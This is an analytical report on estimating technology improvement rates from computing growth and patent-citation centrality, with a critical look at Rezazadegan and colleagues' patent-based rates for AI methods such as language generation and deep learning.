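Computing power that doubles every two years has k = 0.35 and contributes 0.07, which on its own would double output every ten years. Yearly counts of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, and Douglas and Verstyuk use this calculation to explain why they grew only a fifth as fast as computing power. But the match is exact only if the number of researchers hardly grows. Growth of 3% a year would add 0.024 and shorten the doubling time to about seven and a half years. Papers and patents also measure activity, so their growth is not a technology improvement rate in the sense of better performance.

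The benchmark measures, which are closer to performance, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the formula predicts from total US computing. Douglas and Verstyuk think AI's share of that computing has probably grown. As a rough sign of this, they note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI processors, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the computation used to train milestone AI models doubled every six months over the same period. That growth rate is k = 1.39, and a fifth of it is 0.28, or a doubling every 2.5 years, in line with the benchmarks.

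The agreement is striking but easy to overrate. The same source gives a ten-month doubling time for the largest models after 2015, which would put the contribution at 0.17 and the implied doubling time at just over four years. The computation spent on one training run is also only part of what researchers use. The broadest benchmark measure, an index built from thousands of tests, rises when people introduce new tests as well as when systems do better on the old ones.

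The exponent could also be something other than 0.2. Experiments that train the same kind of model with increasing amounts of computation usually find that performance grows in proportion to computation raised to a power between 0.05 and 0.15. These experiments hold the method fixed, while the economic formula covers the whole field, including the invention of new methods, so the two exponents need not be equal. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling computation every six months would contribute 0.14 a year, half as much as with 0.2.

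Either way, a k fitted to AI performance in those years reflects both the methods themselves and how fast people were adding computing power and researchers. If the computation going into AI went back to doubling every two years, its contribution under the economic formula would drop from 0.28 to 0.07, even if no method had become harder to improve. Growth in AI's computing power has to slow eventually, because once AI uses all available computing, its supply can grow only as fast as the total.

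For chips, effort grew steadily enough for decades that a single k described the domain well. For AI, k should be reported with the growth of its inputs, just as a car's fuel consumption should be reported with its speed. Alternatively, researchers can measure algorithmic progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. This removes the effect of growing computing power, but not the effect of more people looking for better algorithms.

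## Estimating the rate from patent citations

Most technologies have no performance record long enough to fit a line to, but nearly all have patents. Every patent cites earlier related patents, and the patent-based method estimates k from these citations. Magee developed the method first with Christopher Benson and later with Giorgio Triulzi and Jeff Alstott.

### Finding a domain's patents

The first step is to decide which patents belong to the domain. A keyword search misses patents that use other words and picks up many irrelevant ones. Patent offices also sort patents into classes, but Triulzi and Magee point out that the usual classification systems go by function or by scientific principle, whereas defining a domain requires both. Benson and Magee's solution is to keep only the patents that fall in both the relevant US class and the relevant international class. Milling machines, for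 example, are the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C.

Basnet and Magee (2021), in *Technological Improvement Rates and Evolution of Energy-Based Therapeutics*, describe how to find the right pair of classes. They studied devices that treat patients with electricity, magnetism, microwaves, light or ultrasound. They began each search with keywords to get a rough seed set of patents, then scored every class by the average of its precision (the share of the class that belongs to the seed set) and its recall (the share of the seed set that belongs to the class). If a class of 1,000 patents contains 400 of the 500 in the seed set, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its score is 0.6. A very broad class might have perfect recall, but its precision would be close to zero.

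They then paired the top classes from the two systems and collected the patents listed in both. Two people independently read 300 patents from each set, the 100 with the most early citations and 200 chosen at random from the rest. A set is usable only if at least 75% of its patents are relevant. For electrical stimulation, one class from each system was enough and gave 4,613 patents, 90% of them relevant. For magnetic stimulation, they used several subclasses from each system, which gave 658 patents, 98% of them relevant.

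### Counting early citations

The simplest approach is to count how often later patents cite a domain's patents. Benson and Magee compared ten patent statistics with the measured improvement rates of 28 domains. Domains that cite more scientific literature did not improve significantly faster, and neither did domains that draw on a wider range of other domains. The best single predictor was the average number of citations a patent receives in its first three years, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. This correlation stayed fairly stable when they randomly split the domains into two halves, ten times.

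On its own, the early citation count accounted for 53% of the variation in k. Adding the average publication year of the domain's patents raised this to 64%:

k = 0.141 × (citations within three years) + 0.0155 × (average publication year) − 31.197

The average domain in the sample had 2.96 early citations per patent and an average publication date of 2000.7, which gives k = 0.23, as expected. The coefficients come from Benson and Magee's *Correction* (2016). The original article rounded the coefficient on publication date from 0.0155 to 0.02. Because this coefficient is multiplied by about 2,000, the rounded coefficients give the same average domain a k of about 9.3.

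The publication year is also the formula's weak point. Benson and Magee included it because newer domains may improve faster, and in their sample they did. But the formula adds 0.0155 to k for every calendar year, so a domain whose patents are ten years newer gets an extra 0.155, about twice the measured rate for batteries. For a domain with the sample's lowest citation count and earliest average date, the formula gives a k of −0.03, which would mean that performance gets worse every year. Citation counts have a similar problem with dates, because patents from different periods cite at different rates.

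### Counting paths through the network

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, replaced the citation count with a patent's centrality in the whole US citation network of 5,259,906 patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Patents cite earlier patents, so if a citation means that one invention built on another, knowledge flows from the cited patent to the citing one. A patent's centrality is the number of paths along which knowledge could have flowed through it, which is the number of paths leading in multiplied by the number leading out.

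Suppose, in a network of six patents, that patent C cites A and B, D cites C, and E and F both cite D. Knowledge can flow to C from two earlier patents, A and B, and from C to three later ones, D, E and F. Each earlier patent can be paired with each later one, so 2 × 3 = 6 paths pass through C.

| Patent | Citations received | Paths in | Paths out | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
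| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C have one citation each, so a citation count can't distinguish them. The path count distinguishes C from A and B, because C connects earlier work with later work, while A and B are only starting points. D has twice as many citations as C but the same centrality.

There is independent evidence that a patent's position in the citation network carries information that citation counts lack. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017) tested several measures on 112 patents that experts had identified as historically significant. They used a different measure of centrality, Google's PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from important patents. PageRank found the significant patents better than citation counts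 did, and this advantage disappeared when the citations were randomly shuffled. However, this result concerns individual inventions and does not directly show how fast a domain improves.

### Correcting for age and citation habits

Raw path counts are not comparable between patents of different ages. If two new patents, G and H, cite E, the centrality of C rises from 6 to 10 and that of D from 6 to 12, although neither invention has changed. Patents in fields where citations are more common also have higher counts, regardless of their importance.

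Triulzi and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first generate 1,000 randomised versions of the network by shuffling which patent cites which, while each patent keeps the number of citations it makes and receives. This gives the range of centralities that a patent with those citation numbers might have had by chance. They then express its actual centrality as a distance from the random average:

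z = (actual centrality − average random centrality) / standard deviation of random centralities

If a patent has 600 paths through it, and the random networks average 400 with a standard deviation of 100, then z is 2. A patent that cites many others and is cited by many also has many paths through it in the random networks, so its citation counts alone do not raise its z.

The second step ranks the z-values among patents of the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1, to give the normalised centrality. A patent from 1980 is compared only with others from 1980, so thirty-five extra years of accumulated paths no longer raise its score.

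The best predictor of the improvement rate was the centrality of the patents that a domain's patents cite, measured the year before. This centrality can be calculated as soon as a patent appears, without waiting for later citations. Benson and Magee report that about 90% of patents' citations go to patents outside their own domain, so this predictor mainly describes the sources a domain draws on.

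Averaging over all the domain's patents then gives a single number, X. For 3D printing X is 0.675, so the average 3D printing patent draws on more central predecessors than about two thirds of the patents from its year. Among the thirty domains with measured rates, X ranges from 0.265 for milling machines to 0.782 for electronic computation.

### From centrality to k

The last step is a regression on those thirty domains, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of k against X. Singh and colleagues give its coefficients as 6.15987 and −5.01885, so that, rounded,

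k = exp(6.16 · X − 5.02) × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the training domains around the line, in units of ln k. The second factor is needed because averaging logarithms and converting back gives less than the ordinary average. For example, rates of 0.1 and 0.4 have an ordinary average of 0.25, but this method gives 0.2. In the published estimates the factor is about 1.22, which implies a σ of 0.63.

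For 3D printing the calculation is

6.16 × 0.675 − 5.02 = −0.86

exp(−0.86) × 1.22 = 0.52

The measured rate is 0.376, so the estimate of 0.52 is 37% too high. This is still an acceptable result, since the estimate is within the measured rate's wide margin of error.

Because X is in the exponent, small differences in centrality have a large effect on k. Adding 0.1 to X multiplies k by 1.85. Unlike the earlier formula, this one can't give a negative k. But X must be between 0 and 1, which limits k to between about 0.008 and 3.8, so even a technology that had stopped improving would get a positive rate.

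### Why central patents might go with fast improvement

One possible explanation builds on Basnet and Magee's pool of ideas, which every domain can draw on but some absorb more easily than others. A domain whose patents cite inventions that connect many technologies may be good at absorbing ideas from elsewhere. Centrality would then be a sign of an underlying property, such as having components that engineers can change without disrupting the rest of the design.

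Fast improvement could also cause high centrality. If a technology gets better quickly, inventors in many other fields start using it and citing its patents, which makes those patents central. This would most directly raise the centrality of the domain's own patents, but it could also raise that of the patents they cite, since a fast-growing field adds citation paths through its predecessors. The randomisation doesn't remove this effect entirely, because it fixes how many citations a patent has but not which patents they come from.

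Citations are an ambiguous record of influence. Mariani and colleagues note that a citation may mean that an invention builds on an earlier one or only that it serves a similar purpose. A long list of references may mean that the invention drew on rich sources, or that other people had already claimed much of the idea.

Benson and Magee say it would be unacceptable to read their correlations as causal. Citing more central patents in engine applications would not make engines improve faster. This hardly matters for estimating k, provided that centrality and improvement are related in new domains as they are in the thirty measured ones. That assumption is most doubtful for software, because none of the thirty domains is software and citation practices may differ for software patents.

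### Predicting one half of the domains from the other

To choose among the possible predictors, Triulzi and colleagues repeatedly drew fifteen of the thirty domains at random, fitted a regression to them, and used it to predict the rates of the other fifteen. They did this for successive years up to 2015, each time using only the patents granted by then. They wanted a predictor that was accurate and whose accuracy depended little on which domains were in the training half or on the year the patent data ended. Two versions of normalised centrality did best. The final formula uses the better of the two, fitted to all thirty domains, and accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

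Using fifteen domains to predict another fifteen is a much better test than fitting a curve to thirty points and reporting the fit. The predictions are reasonably good, so the relationship doesn't depend on two or three lucky cases. The relationship also appears with early patents, which suggests that a domain's centrality changes slowly.

But it is not quite a test of forecasting. Triulzi and Magee describe cutting off the patent data at each year, but the rate to be predicted is a single number per domain, calculated from the whole performance series. A prediction from patents up to 1990 was therefore scored partly against progress made before then. They also used the same thirty domains to select the predictor and to test it, which tends to make the selected predictor look more accurate than it is. And all thirty domains have long performance records, whereas the method is meant to estimate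 rates for technologies without them.

Hybrid corn came closest to a test on new data. Barry and colleagues compared measured gains in yield with the predictions of two earlier patent-based formulas, neither of which had been fitted to corn. The current formula's training set includes corn, but the formula still estimates corn's rate at 0.048, four times the measured 0.012.

### How large the errors are

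Triulzi and Magee's table lists an estimated and a measured rate for every domain, but gives no margins of error for the estimates. The margins below were calculated for this report from the figures in that table.

| Domain | X | Patent-based k | Measured k | Estimate ÷ measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.286 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 4.0 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.445 | 0.124 | 0.293 | 0.4 |
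| Solar panels | 0.488 | 0.161 | 0.095 | 1.7 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.504 | 0.179 | 0.048 | 3.7 |
| Optical telecommunication | 0.624 | 0.375 | 0.651 | 0.6 |
| Integrated circuits | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.363 | 1.2 |
| Memory chips | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.432 | 1.1 |
| 3D printing | 0.675 | 0.516 | 0.376 | 1.4 |
| Electronic computation | 0.782 | 1.02 | 0.330 | 3.1 |

The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. The three largest errors are overestimates for corn, magnets and electronic computation.

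The thirty residuals, each the logarithm of a measured rate minus the value on the fitted line, have a standard deviation of about 0.6. For a new domain near the middle of the range, the 95% band extends roughly two standard deviations either way, plus a little for uncertainty in the line itself. This is 1.25 in log units, or a factor of about 3.5 in each direction. The band is centred on the line before the correction factor of 1.22 is applied. For 3D printing, the centre is 0.42 and the band runs from about 0.12 to 1.5, which corresponds to doubling times from nearly six years to less than six months.

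This band is wide, but it would be wider without patents. Guessing the typical rate of 0.15 for every domain would require a band spanning a factor of seven to eight in either direction. Some of the scatter comes from errors in the measured rates, so the patent-based estimates may be somewhat closer to the true rates than to the measured ones.

Comparisons between two domains have more error than a single estimate, since both estimates can be wrong. If the errors are independent and have a spread of 0.6, a domain with twice the estimated rate of another is actually improving faster about 79% of the time. A fourfold difference raises this to 95%. For example, Basnet and Magee's medical study estimated k at between 0.12 and 0.85 for the five kinds of stimulation device, and at 0.05 for pharmaceuticals. If the formula holds for medicine at all, the fastest of the five is almost certainly improving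 faster than pharmaceuticals. For the slowest, the odds are about five to one, which is less certain than the paper's "significantly higher" suggests.

### Trouble at the fast end

Evidence for the formula matters most for fast technologies, where the training data are weakest. Only nine of the thirty domains have an X above 0.6, and among them the correlation between X and the logarithm of the measured rate is practically zero. This doesn't prove that centrality stops mattering, because nine points are few and any correlation looks weaker over a narrow range. But most of the formula's success comes from distinguishing fast domains from slow ones, and the data don't show that it can rank the fast ones.

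Electronic computation is the training domain nearest to AI, and it has by far the highest centrality. The formula estimates its rate at 1.02, which means doubling every eight months, but the measured rate is 0.33, which means doubling every two years. This is one of the formula's worst errors. Noise in the measurements can't explain the gap, because the performance series has 19 points and the 95% interval for the measured rate is only about 0.27 to 0.39. The comparison also slightly understates the formula's error, because electronic computation was itself used to fit the line. Refitting without it raises the slope from 6.2 to 6.8 and the estimate to about 1.2.

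The choice of metric may explain the gap between the predicted and measured rates. The measured rate is for calculations per second, which captures faster hardware but leaves out programs that need fewer calculations to do the same job. If patents on electronic computation cover both kinds of progress, their centrality may reflect a higher true rate. But to close the gap, program efficiency would have to improve at 0.69 a year, doubling every year, and the table has no data to check this. At present the only data point in the region where software belongs lies far below the line.

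None of the thirty training domains has a measured rate above 0.651. The formula reaches that rate at an X of 0.71, so any domain with a higher X gets an estimate above every measured rate. Such estimates are extrapolations. They assume that the line stays straight beyond its last point, where it is already off by a factor of three.

### A rate for almost every technology

Singh and colleagues applied the method to 1,757 domains, which cover 97% of the US patent system according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. They defined the domains by overlapping the two classification systems throughout. Reading 300 patents from each domain would have meant reading more than half a million, so they used an algorithm to match patents with domains.

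The survey used a second version of the formula, with the coefficients 6.217219 and −4.974221. In this version, X is the centrality of the domain's own patents three years after filing, rather than the centrality of the patents they cite. The two versions are similar but give different estimates. Before the correction factor is applied, the first gives 0.42 for 3D printing and the second gives about 0.32. For hybrid corn, they give 0.039 and 0.020, so changing the predictor can roughly halve an estimate.

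The estimated rates run from 0.019 to 2.288 in the preprint and from 0.02 to 2.16 in the published version, with hair removal and wrinkle treatment at the bottom of the published range and systems for exchanging information over several channels at the top. Most technologies improve slowly, with more than 80% of the domains below 0.25. Magee told MIT News that the domains ahead of integrated circuits are predominantly based on software and algorithms. For circuits, he used the patent-based rate of 0.42 rather than the measured rate of 0.363.

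The broad pattern in the estimates is probably right. The fastest estimate is more than a hundred times the slowest, too large a gap for the errors alone to produce, and the measured rates also show the contrast between mechanical and digital technologies. The individual figures for software are less reliable. A rate of 2.288 requires an X of at least 0.9, well beyond the 0.782 of electronic computation. Even if the line continues straight, its position is less certain that far out, and the 95% band widens to more than a factor of four either way, from about 0.4 to 8. A k of 8 would mean performance growing about 3,000-fold in a year, which is a good reason not to take the upper half of the band literally.

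### Use by other researchers

Other researchers have begun to use the survey as data. In *Digital technologies, technological improvement rates, and innovations “Made in Switzerland”*, Niggli and Rutzer (2023) assigned its rates to 283,431 US patents filed between 2010 and 2015 and split the patents into digital and non-digital ones. They report that digital technologies are currently improving fastest, and also examine how improvement rates relate to breakthrough innovations.

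Niggli and Rutzer use the estimates more than they test them. They identify breakthroughs by the number of later patents that cite them, and the rates are also calculated from citations between patents, using a patent's place among them. Breakthroughs and rates could therefore be related even if neither had much to do with how fast products improve. The finding about digital technologies also assumes that the formula is right for fast-improving technologies, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

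A real test would need new performance series, ideally for several technologies with an X above 0.7, collected by people who had not seen the patent-based estimates. The group behind the method has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in it, because it founded a company, TechNext, and applied for a patent. Triulzi and Magee made such a test easier to run by publishing the centrality of all 5.26 million patents, but performance data for software is still missing.

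## Estimated rates for AI methods from patents

AI has no agreed performance series to fit a line to, but it has many patents, so Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the patent-based method to its subfields. Earlier studies of AI patents had mostly counted them, which measures how active a field is but not how fast it improves. Among the thirty training domains, for example, wind turbines have more patents than magnetic resonance imaging (2,493 versus 1,769), but Triulzi and Magee list a much lower measured rate for wind turbines (0.092 versus 0.475).

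### Twenty thousand patents

Rezazadegan and colleagues downloaded records of more than 6 million US patents granted up to September 2020, with about 85 million citations between them. The published centralities stopped at 2015, so they recalculated all of them. They left out other countries' patents because inventors usually patent important inventions in the US eventually.

Finding the AI patents was harder because many AI methods have no patent class of their own, and patents that use AI often belong to classes for something else. Rezazadegan and colleagues started with a search scheme from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which selects patents by class, keyword or a combination of the two. The search returned many highly central patents that had little to do with the AI method they were supposed to represent, so they switched to a stricter scheme from the Organisation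 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under this scheme, a patent counts as AI if it belongs to certain international classes, belongs to certain other classes and contains an AI keyword, or contains three AI keywords whatever its class.

They tightened the scheme further by searching only the abstract and the claims, the part that defines what the patent protects. They did this because many patents mention neural networks in the background section but never use them. This left 19,978 patents.

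The study then used keywords to sort these patents into two kinds of group: technical methods, such as logic programming, and applications, such as computer vision. A patent can belong to several groups. Neither kind is a technological domain in the full sense, since logic programming has many functions and computer vision draws on many bodies of knowledge. The study doesn't test whether the formula works for such groups.

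The predictor, X, is the centrality of cited patents, because using the centrality of each group's own patents would have excluded all patents filed after 2017.

### The estimates

The article's text gives these rates:

| Group | Type | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language generation | application | 1.96 | 4 months |
| Predictive analytics | application | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Dialogue systems | application | 1.20 | 7 months |
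| Sentiment analysis | application | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Rule-based machine learning | method | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Distributed AI | application | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Multi-task learning | method | 0.86 | 10 months |
| Knowledge representation | application | 0.76 | 11 months |
| Cognitive modelling | method | 0.73 | 11 months |
| Logic programming | method | 0.73 | 11 months |
| Speech processing | application | 0.72 | 12 months |
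| Meta-learning | method | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Autonomous vehicles | application | 0.66 | 13 months |
| Semi-supervised learning | method | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Robotics | application | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Computer vision | application | 0.47 | 18 months |
| Signal separation | application | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | application | 0.10 | 6.9 years |

Rule-based machine learning, the fastest-improving method, learns many rules from data, each covering some of the cases. Most other methods fit one model to all the cases. Rule-based machine learning also differs from older expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand. Multi-task learning trains a system on several problems at once, and meta-learning automates the design or tuning of learning algorithms. Semi-supervised learning supplements a small amount of labelled data with unlabelled data, which is much cheaper.

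Rezazadegan and colleagues consider deep learning perhaps their most striking result. They call its improvement rate below average for a technical method and plot it in a chart, but don't give the number in the text. They also list deep learning among the sixteen methods that improve more slowly than semi-supervised learning, so its rate is under 0.65. The others include reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), decision trees and neuromorphic computing, which imitates biological neurons in software or hardware.

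Thirteen of the eighteen rates in the table are higher than the fastest measured rate in the training data, 0.651 for optical telecommunication. It is also unclear what the estimated rates measure. A k of 1.96 means that language generation gets about seven times better each year, but the study has no metric for language generation to which that increase could apply. The formula's scale comes from simple engineering ratios such as watts per kilogram, so the estimate is at best a rate for some equivalent ratio for generated text.

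For AI as a whole, the study reports a rate second only to that of optical telecommunication among the thirty training domains. This puts AI between wireless transmission, at 0.504, and optical telecommunication, at 0.651. But the comparison uses a patent-based rate for AI and measured rates for the other technologies. If all the rates are patent-based, electronic computation ranks first at 1.02, although the formula overestimates its rate by a factor of three, and optical telecommunication falls to 0.375. AI then ranks second or third, about level with 3D printing at 0.516.

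AI's overall rate is lower than most of the rates in the table, probably because it averages over all the patents and the large groups have low rates. According to WIPO, 49% of AI patents mention computer vision, which has a rate of only 0.47.

### Two apparent slips in the formula

Rezazadegan and colleagues give the formula as

k = exp(6.22 · X − 4.97) × exp(σ²/2)

and describe σ as the standard deviation of centrality among a domain's patents. This doesn't match the original method. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the last factor can't exceed 1.13. In Triulzi and Magee's table the factor is about 1.21 for domains near the middle of the range, such as permanent magnets, and about 1.25 at the two ends, for hybrid corn and electronic computation. The prediction error of a regression behaves in just this way, since it grows with distance from the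 average case.

The coefficients seem to come from the wrong version of the formula. They belong to the version Singh and colleagues used in their survey, which relies on the centrality of a domain's own patents rather than that of the patents they cite. Using these coefficients raises the estimates by 7 to 10%.

The error in the published rates depends on whether the first mistake is in the calculation or only in the description. Rezazadegan and colleagues ran a lightly modified version of Alstott and Triulzi's published code, so they may well have calculated σ correctly and described it wrongly. In that case, the AI rates are 7 to 10% too high. If they used the spread of centrality, the two mistakes partly cancel and the rates are about 10% too low.

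Each error is small compared with the formula's own error, and neither changes the ranking much. The swap can't change the order because both sets of coefficients give a higher rate for a higher X. The wrong σ could reverse the order of two groups only if their rates are within 13% of each other, as with rule-based machine learning and multi-task learning.

### How far to trust the ranking

With the formula's error of about 0.6 in ln k, and independent errors for the two groups, the probability that the group with the higher estimate really is improving faster is as follows:

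| Comparison | Estimated rates | Probability that the first is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine learning and multi-task learning | 0.92 and 0.86 | 53% |
| Rule-based machine learning and semi-supervised learning | 0.92 and 0.65 | 66% |
| Language generation and predictive analytics | 1.96 and 1.38 | 66% |
| Rule-based machine learning and computer vision | 0.92 and 0.47 | 78% |
| Language generation and computer vision | 1.96 and 0.47 | 95% |
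| Computer vision and brain-computer interfaces | 0.47 and 0.10 | 96% |

The order of the top methods is therefore nearly as likely to be wrong as right, while the contrast between the fastest and slowest applications is fairly reliable. The probability that rule-based machine learning improved faster than deep learning is 69% if deep learning's estimated rate is 0.6, and 83% if it is 0.4. This is some evidence that deep learning was slower, but it shouldn't do much to change the mind of a reader who already had good reasons to think otherwise.

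Rezazadegan and colleagues made a similar calculation. Assuming normally distributed errors, they charted the likelihood that each method is improving faster than each of the others, and concluded that several methods are likely to outpace deep learning. "Likely" is fair for odds of three or four to one, but the article's advice on where to invest needs stronger odds.

Treating the errors as independent may overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between AI groups. If something about software makes all AI patents more central than their performance warrants, the resulting error is the same for every AI group and cancels out when the groups are compared. If half of the error variance were shared in this way, the probability that rule-based machine learning is improving faster than computer vision would rise from 78% to 86%.

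But the formula is weak for fast-improving domains, which affects these estimates. The published rates imply a centrality value, X, between about 0.70 and 0.78 for all six methods in the table of estimates. X for rule-based machine learning is less than 0.06 higher than for semi-supervised learning and about 0.11 higher than for computer vision. Among the training domains, X is 0.13 higher for electronic computation than for integrated circuits, a wider gap than either of those, yet electronic computation has the lower measured rate (0.330 against 0.363). The four fastest applications are more central than any training domain, with X close to 0.9 for language generation, so their rates are extrapolations.

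Rates estimated from small groups of patents have more sampling error. Rule-based machine learning has far fewer patents than deep learning and ranks higher because a larger share of its patents are highly central. If the centralities in a group were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 100 patents would have a standard error of about 0.03, enough to move k by 20% in either direction.

### The reasons given for the ranking

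Rezazadegan and colleagues have no performance data to test the rates against, but they argue that the rates are plausible. They draw on seven criteria for judging AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: accuracy, speed, interpretability (whether people can follow how a system reached its answer), ease of implementation, tolerance of noisy data, energy use and bias. They also cite Basnet and Magee's principles that interacting parts slow a technology's improvement and that absorbing advances from elsewhere speeds it up.

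The principle about interacting parts fits the estimates best. Basnet and Magee stated it before anyone had estimated a rate for robots. It predicts that robots and self-driving cars, which contain physical machinery, will improve more slowly than programs that handle only text, and the estimates match this prediction. The study adds that progress in brain-computer interfaces requires experiments on live mammals, which are expensive and raise legal problems.

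The main objection to deep learning is the resources it requires. Its demand for computation has been growing much faster than the supply of computing power. The study cites estimates that training one large model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, and that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about 4.6 million dollars. Deep learning systems are also much harder to interpret than learned rules.

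Most of these facts describe how good or how expensive deep learning was around 2020, not how fast it was improving. They also can't explain the estimate, because the formula uses only patent citations, and higher electricity costs don't make a patent less central in the citation network.

The growth in computation is a better argument, since it does bear on future progress. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite Thompson and others, who found that improving a deep learning model's performance n times takes about n⁹ times as much computation in practice. Doubling performance would then take 512 times as much. If more computation were the only source of improvement, computation that doubles every six months (a rate of 1.39) would improve performance at only 1.39/9, or about 0.15 a year, which is slower than every application in the table except brain-computer interfaces. This argument doesn't depend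 on the patents, but it assumes a fixed method that gets more and more computation, so it leaves out the better methods that patents are supposed to record. And if it shows that progress must slow as computation runs short, then deep learning has no constant k to estimate.

The study attributes the high rate of rule-based machine learning to borrowing from other fields, since the method uses genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic and Bayesian networks. The study also measured how often patents on one AI method cite patents on another, compared with chance. Deep learning patents often cite patents on fuzzy logic, logic programming, reinforcement learning and several other methods. Patents on meta-learning, which has an improvement rate of 0.69, cite only one other method significantly more often than chance. If borrowing among AI methods explains fast improvement, deep learning should be near the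 top of the ranking by improvement rate and meta-learning near the bottom.

The explanation for language applications has a similar problem. Rezazadegan and colleagues attribute the fast improvement of these applications to the huge supply of text and to methods that learn word meanings from unlabeled text by representing each word as a list of numbers. But the group of patents on such representations is one of the slow technical methods, and the language models cited as examples are neural networks. An application can improve faster than any single method it uses because it benefits from all of them and from better hardware, so investors can learn little from a low rate for deep learning about how fast the products built on it will improve.

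Most of the reasons look like explanations made after the fact. If deep learning had ranked first, its heavy borrowing and its ability to exploit faster chips would have explained that result just as well.

Language generation provides a somewhat better check. The patents end in September 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the boom that followed can't have produced the high estimate. Rezazadegan and colleagues say the recent flurry of activity in text generation validates the estimate. This supports the method, though elsewhere in the article they object to treating activity as a measure of progress. It is also a single success, and the systems behind it were built with deep learning.

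The article nevertheless ends by presenting the fast methods as more worthy of investment and warning that deep learning may run into a computing bottleneck. It also repeats Basnet and Magee's view that extra spending does not speed up a slow domain, though the evidence for this is weak. It suggests that deep learning researchers borrow the strengths of fast methods such as rule-based machine learning. It gives the encouraging example of neural production systems, developed by the team of deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in which neural networks learn the rules. Such systems could count as progress in either method, so the question of which one improves faster has no clear answer.

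### Four definitions of an AI patent

The rates also depend on which patents count as AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four definitions on US patents from 1990 to 2019. The first searches for keywords, mostly to do with neural networks, robotics and language. The second takes patents that cite scientific papers on AI. The third, from WIPO, combines patent classes with keywords. For the fourth, the US Patent and Trademark Office trained a neural network to recognise patents relevant to AI.

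| Definition | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,000 | accelerating |
| WIPO scheme | 159,000 | accelerating |
| Citations of AI research | 178,000 | slowing |
| USPTO classifier | 595,000 | slowing |

The four definitions pick out 732,000 patents in total, but only 1.37% of these, or about 10,000, meet all four. The overlap could not have exceeded 7%, because the smallest set makes up no more than that share of the total. Still, fewer than one in five of the keyword patents appear in all three of the other sets. Keyword lists are not stable either. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the comparison, counted 67,187 keyword patents, a quarter more than the published version.

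Broad definitions capture the spread of AI into other products. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Releases Benchmark Study on the Artificial Intelligence Patent Landscape* (2020) reports that, by the patent office's definition, 25% of all inventors who received a patent in 2018 had used AI in it, up from 1% in 1976. All of those patents may be useful for studying AI's effects on the economy, but they are a poor sample for estimating how fast a method improves, because most probably describe other products with an AI component.

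Rezazadegan and colleagues took the narrow approach, and their set of 19,978 patents is smaller than any of the four. They checked it against the patent office's set and found more than 87% of their patents there. This supports their choice of which patents to include, though a high overlap is easy to get when the other set is about thirty times as large. The check does not cover the patents they left out, and their sample contains only about 3% of those the patent office counts as AI.

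A different definition could easily give different rates. Adding 0.05 to a group's average centrality raises k by 36%, and a search that brings in a few hundred patents on networking or telephones might well add that much. The WIPO scheme had this problem, since the unrelated patents it brought in were often highly central. Rezazadegan and colleagues had a sound reason to drop it, but they could have shown how much the choice matters by publishing the rates under both schemes. Hötte and colleagues recommend that researchers use several definitions before drawing conclusions, which is especially important for this ranking because its top six methods are less than 0.06 apart in centrality.

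### What the patents leave out

Even a perfect search would find only patented inventions. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge this at length and limit their conclusions to industrial, patented AI.

Much of the best-known work in AI was published openly. Nobody patented backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors, although Google patented the transformer, the design behind current language models. Companies also give away important software, such as Meta's PyTorch library for building neural networks and its Llama language models. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *International Importance of Intellectual Property in Artificial Intelligence*, the fast pace of AI has led inventors to protect their work by either patenting or publishing it, and some may publish for strategic reasons. Once an invention is published, it is no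 longer new, so a rival can't patent it.

Other inventions are missing from the patent data because companies keep them secret or the law prevents a patent. The US and Europe both restrict patents on abstract ideas, which can include mathematical methods and algorithms. Inventors can often get around the restriction by claiming a practical use of the algorithm, but the patent then describes a product more than a method. The restriction affects technical methods more than applications, which may partly explain why applications have higher rates.

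These gaps might not change the ranking if every method were missing the same share of its important inventions. But deep learning has an unusually strong culture of preprints and free software, so its patents may be a less representative sample than those of an older method like logic programming. That could make its estimated rate too low, or too high if the missing inventions drew on less central sources, and the patents alone aren't enough to determine which.

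Patents also lag behind the inventions they describe. A patent office usually takes about two years or more to examine an application, so patents granted by September 2020 mostly describe inventions from 2018 or earlier. The predictor relies on even older inventions, because it measures the patents that those patents cite. This delay matters little for a domain that stays much the same for decades, but deep learning changed a great deal in those years, so the estimate may mainly reflect an earlier generation of methods. The study also cites the argument that patenting is less useful when a technology changes faster than the office can process applications.

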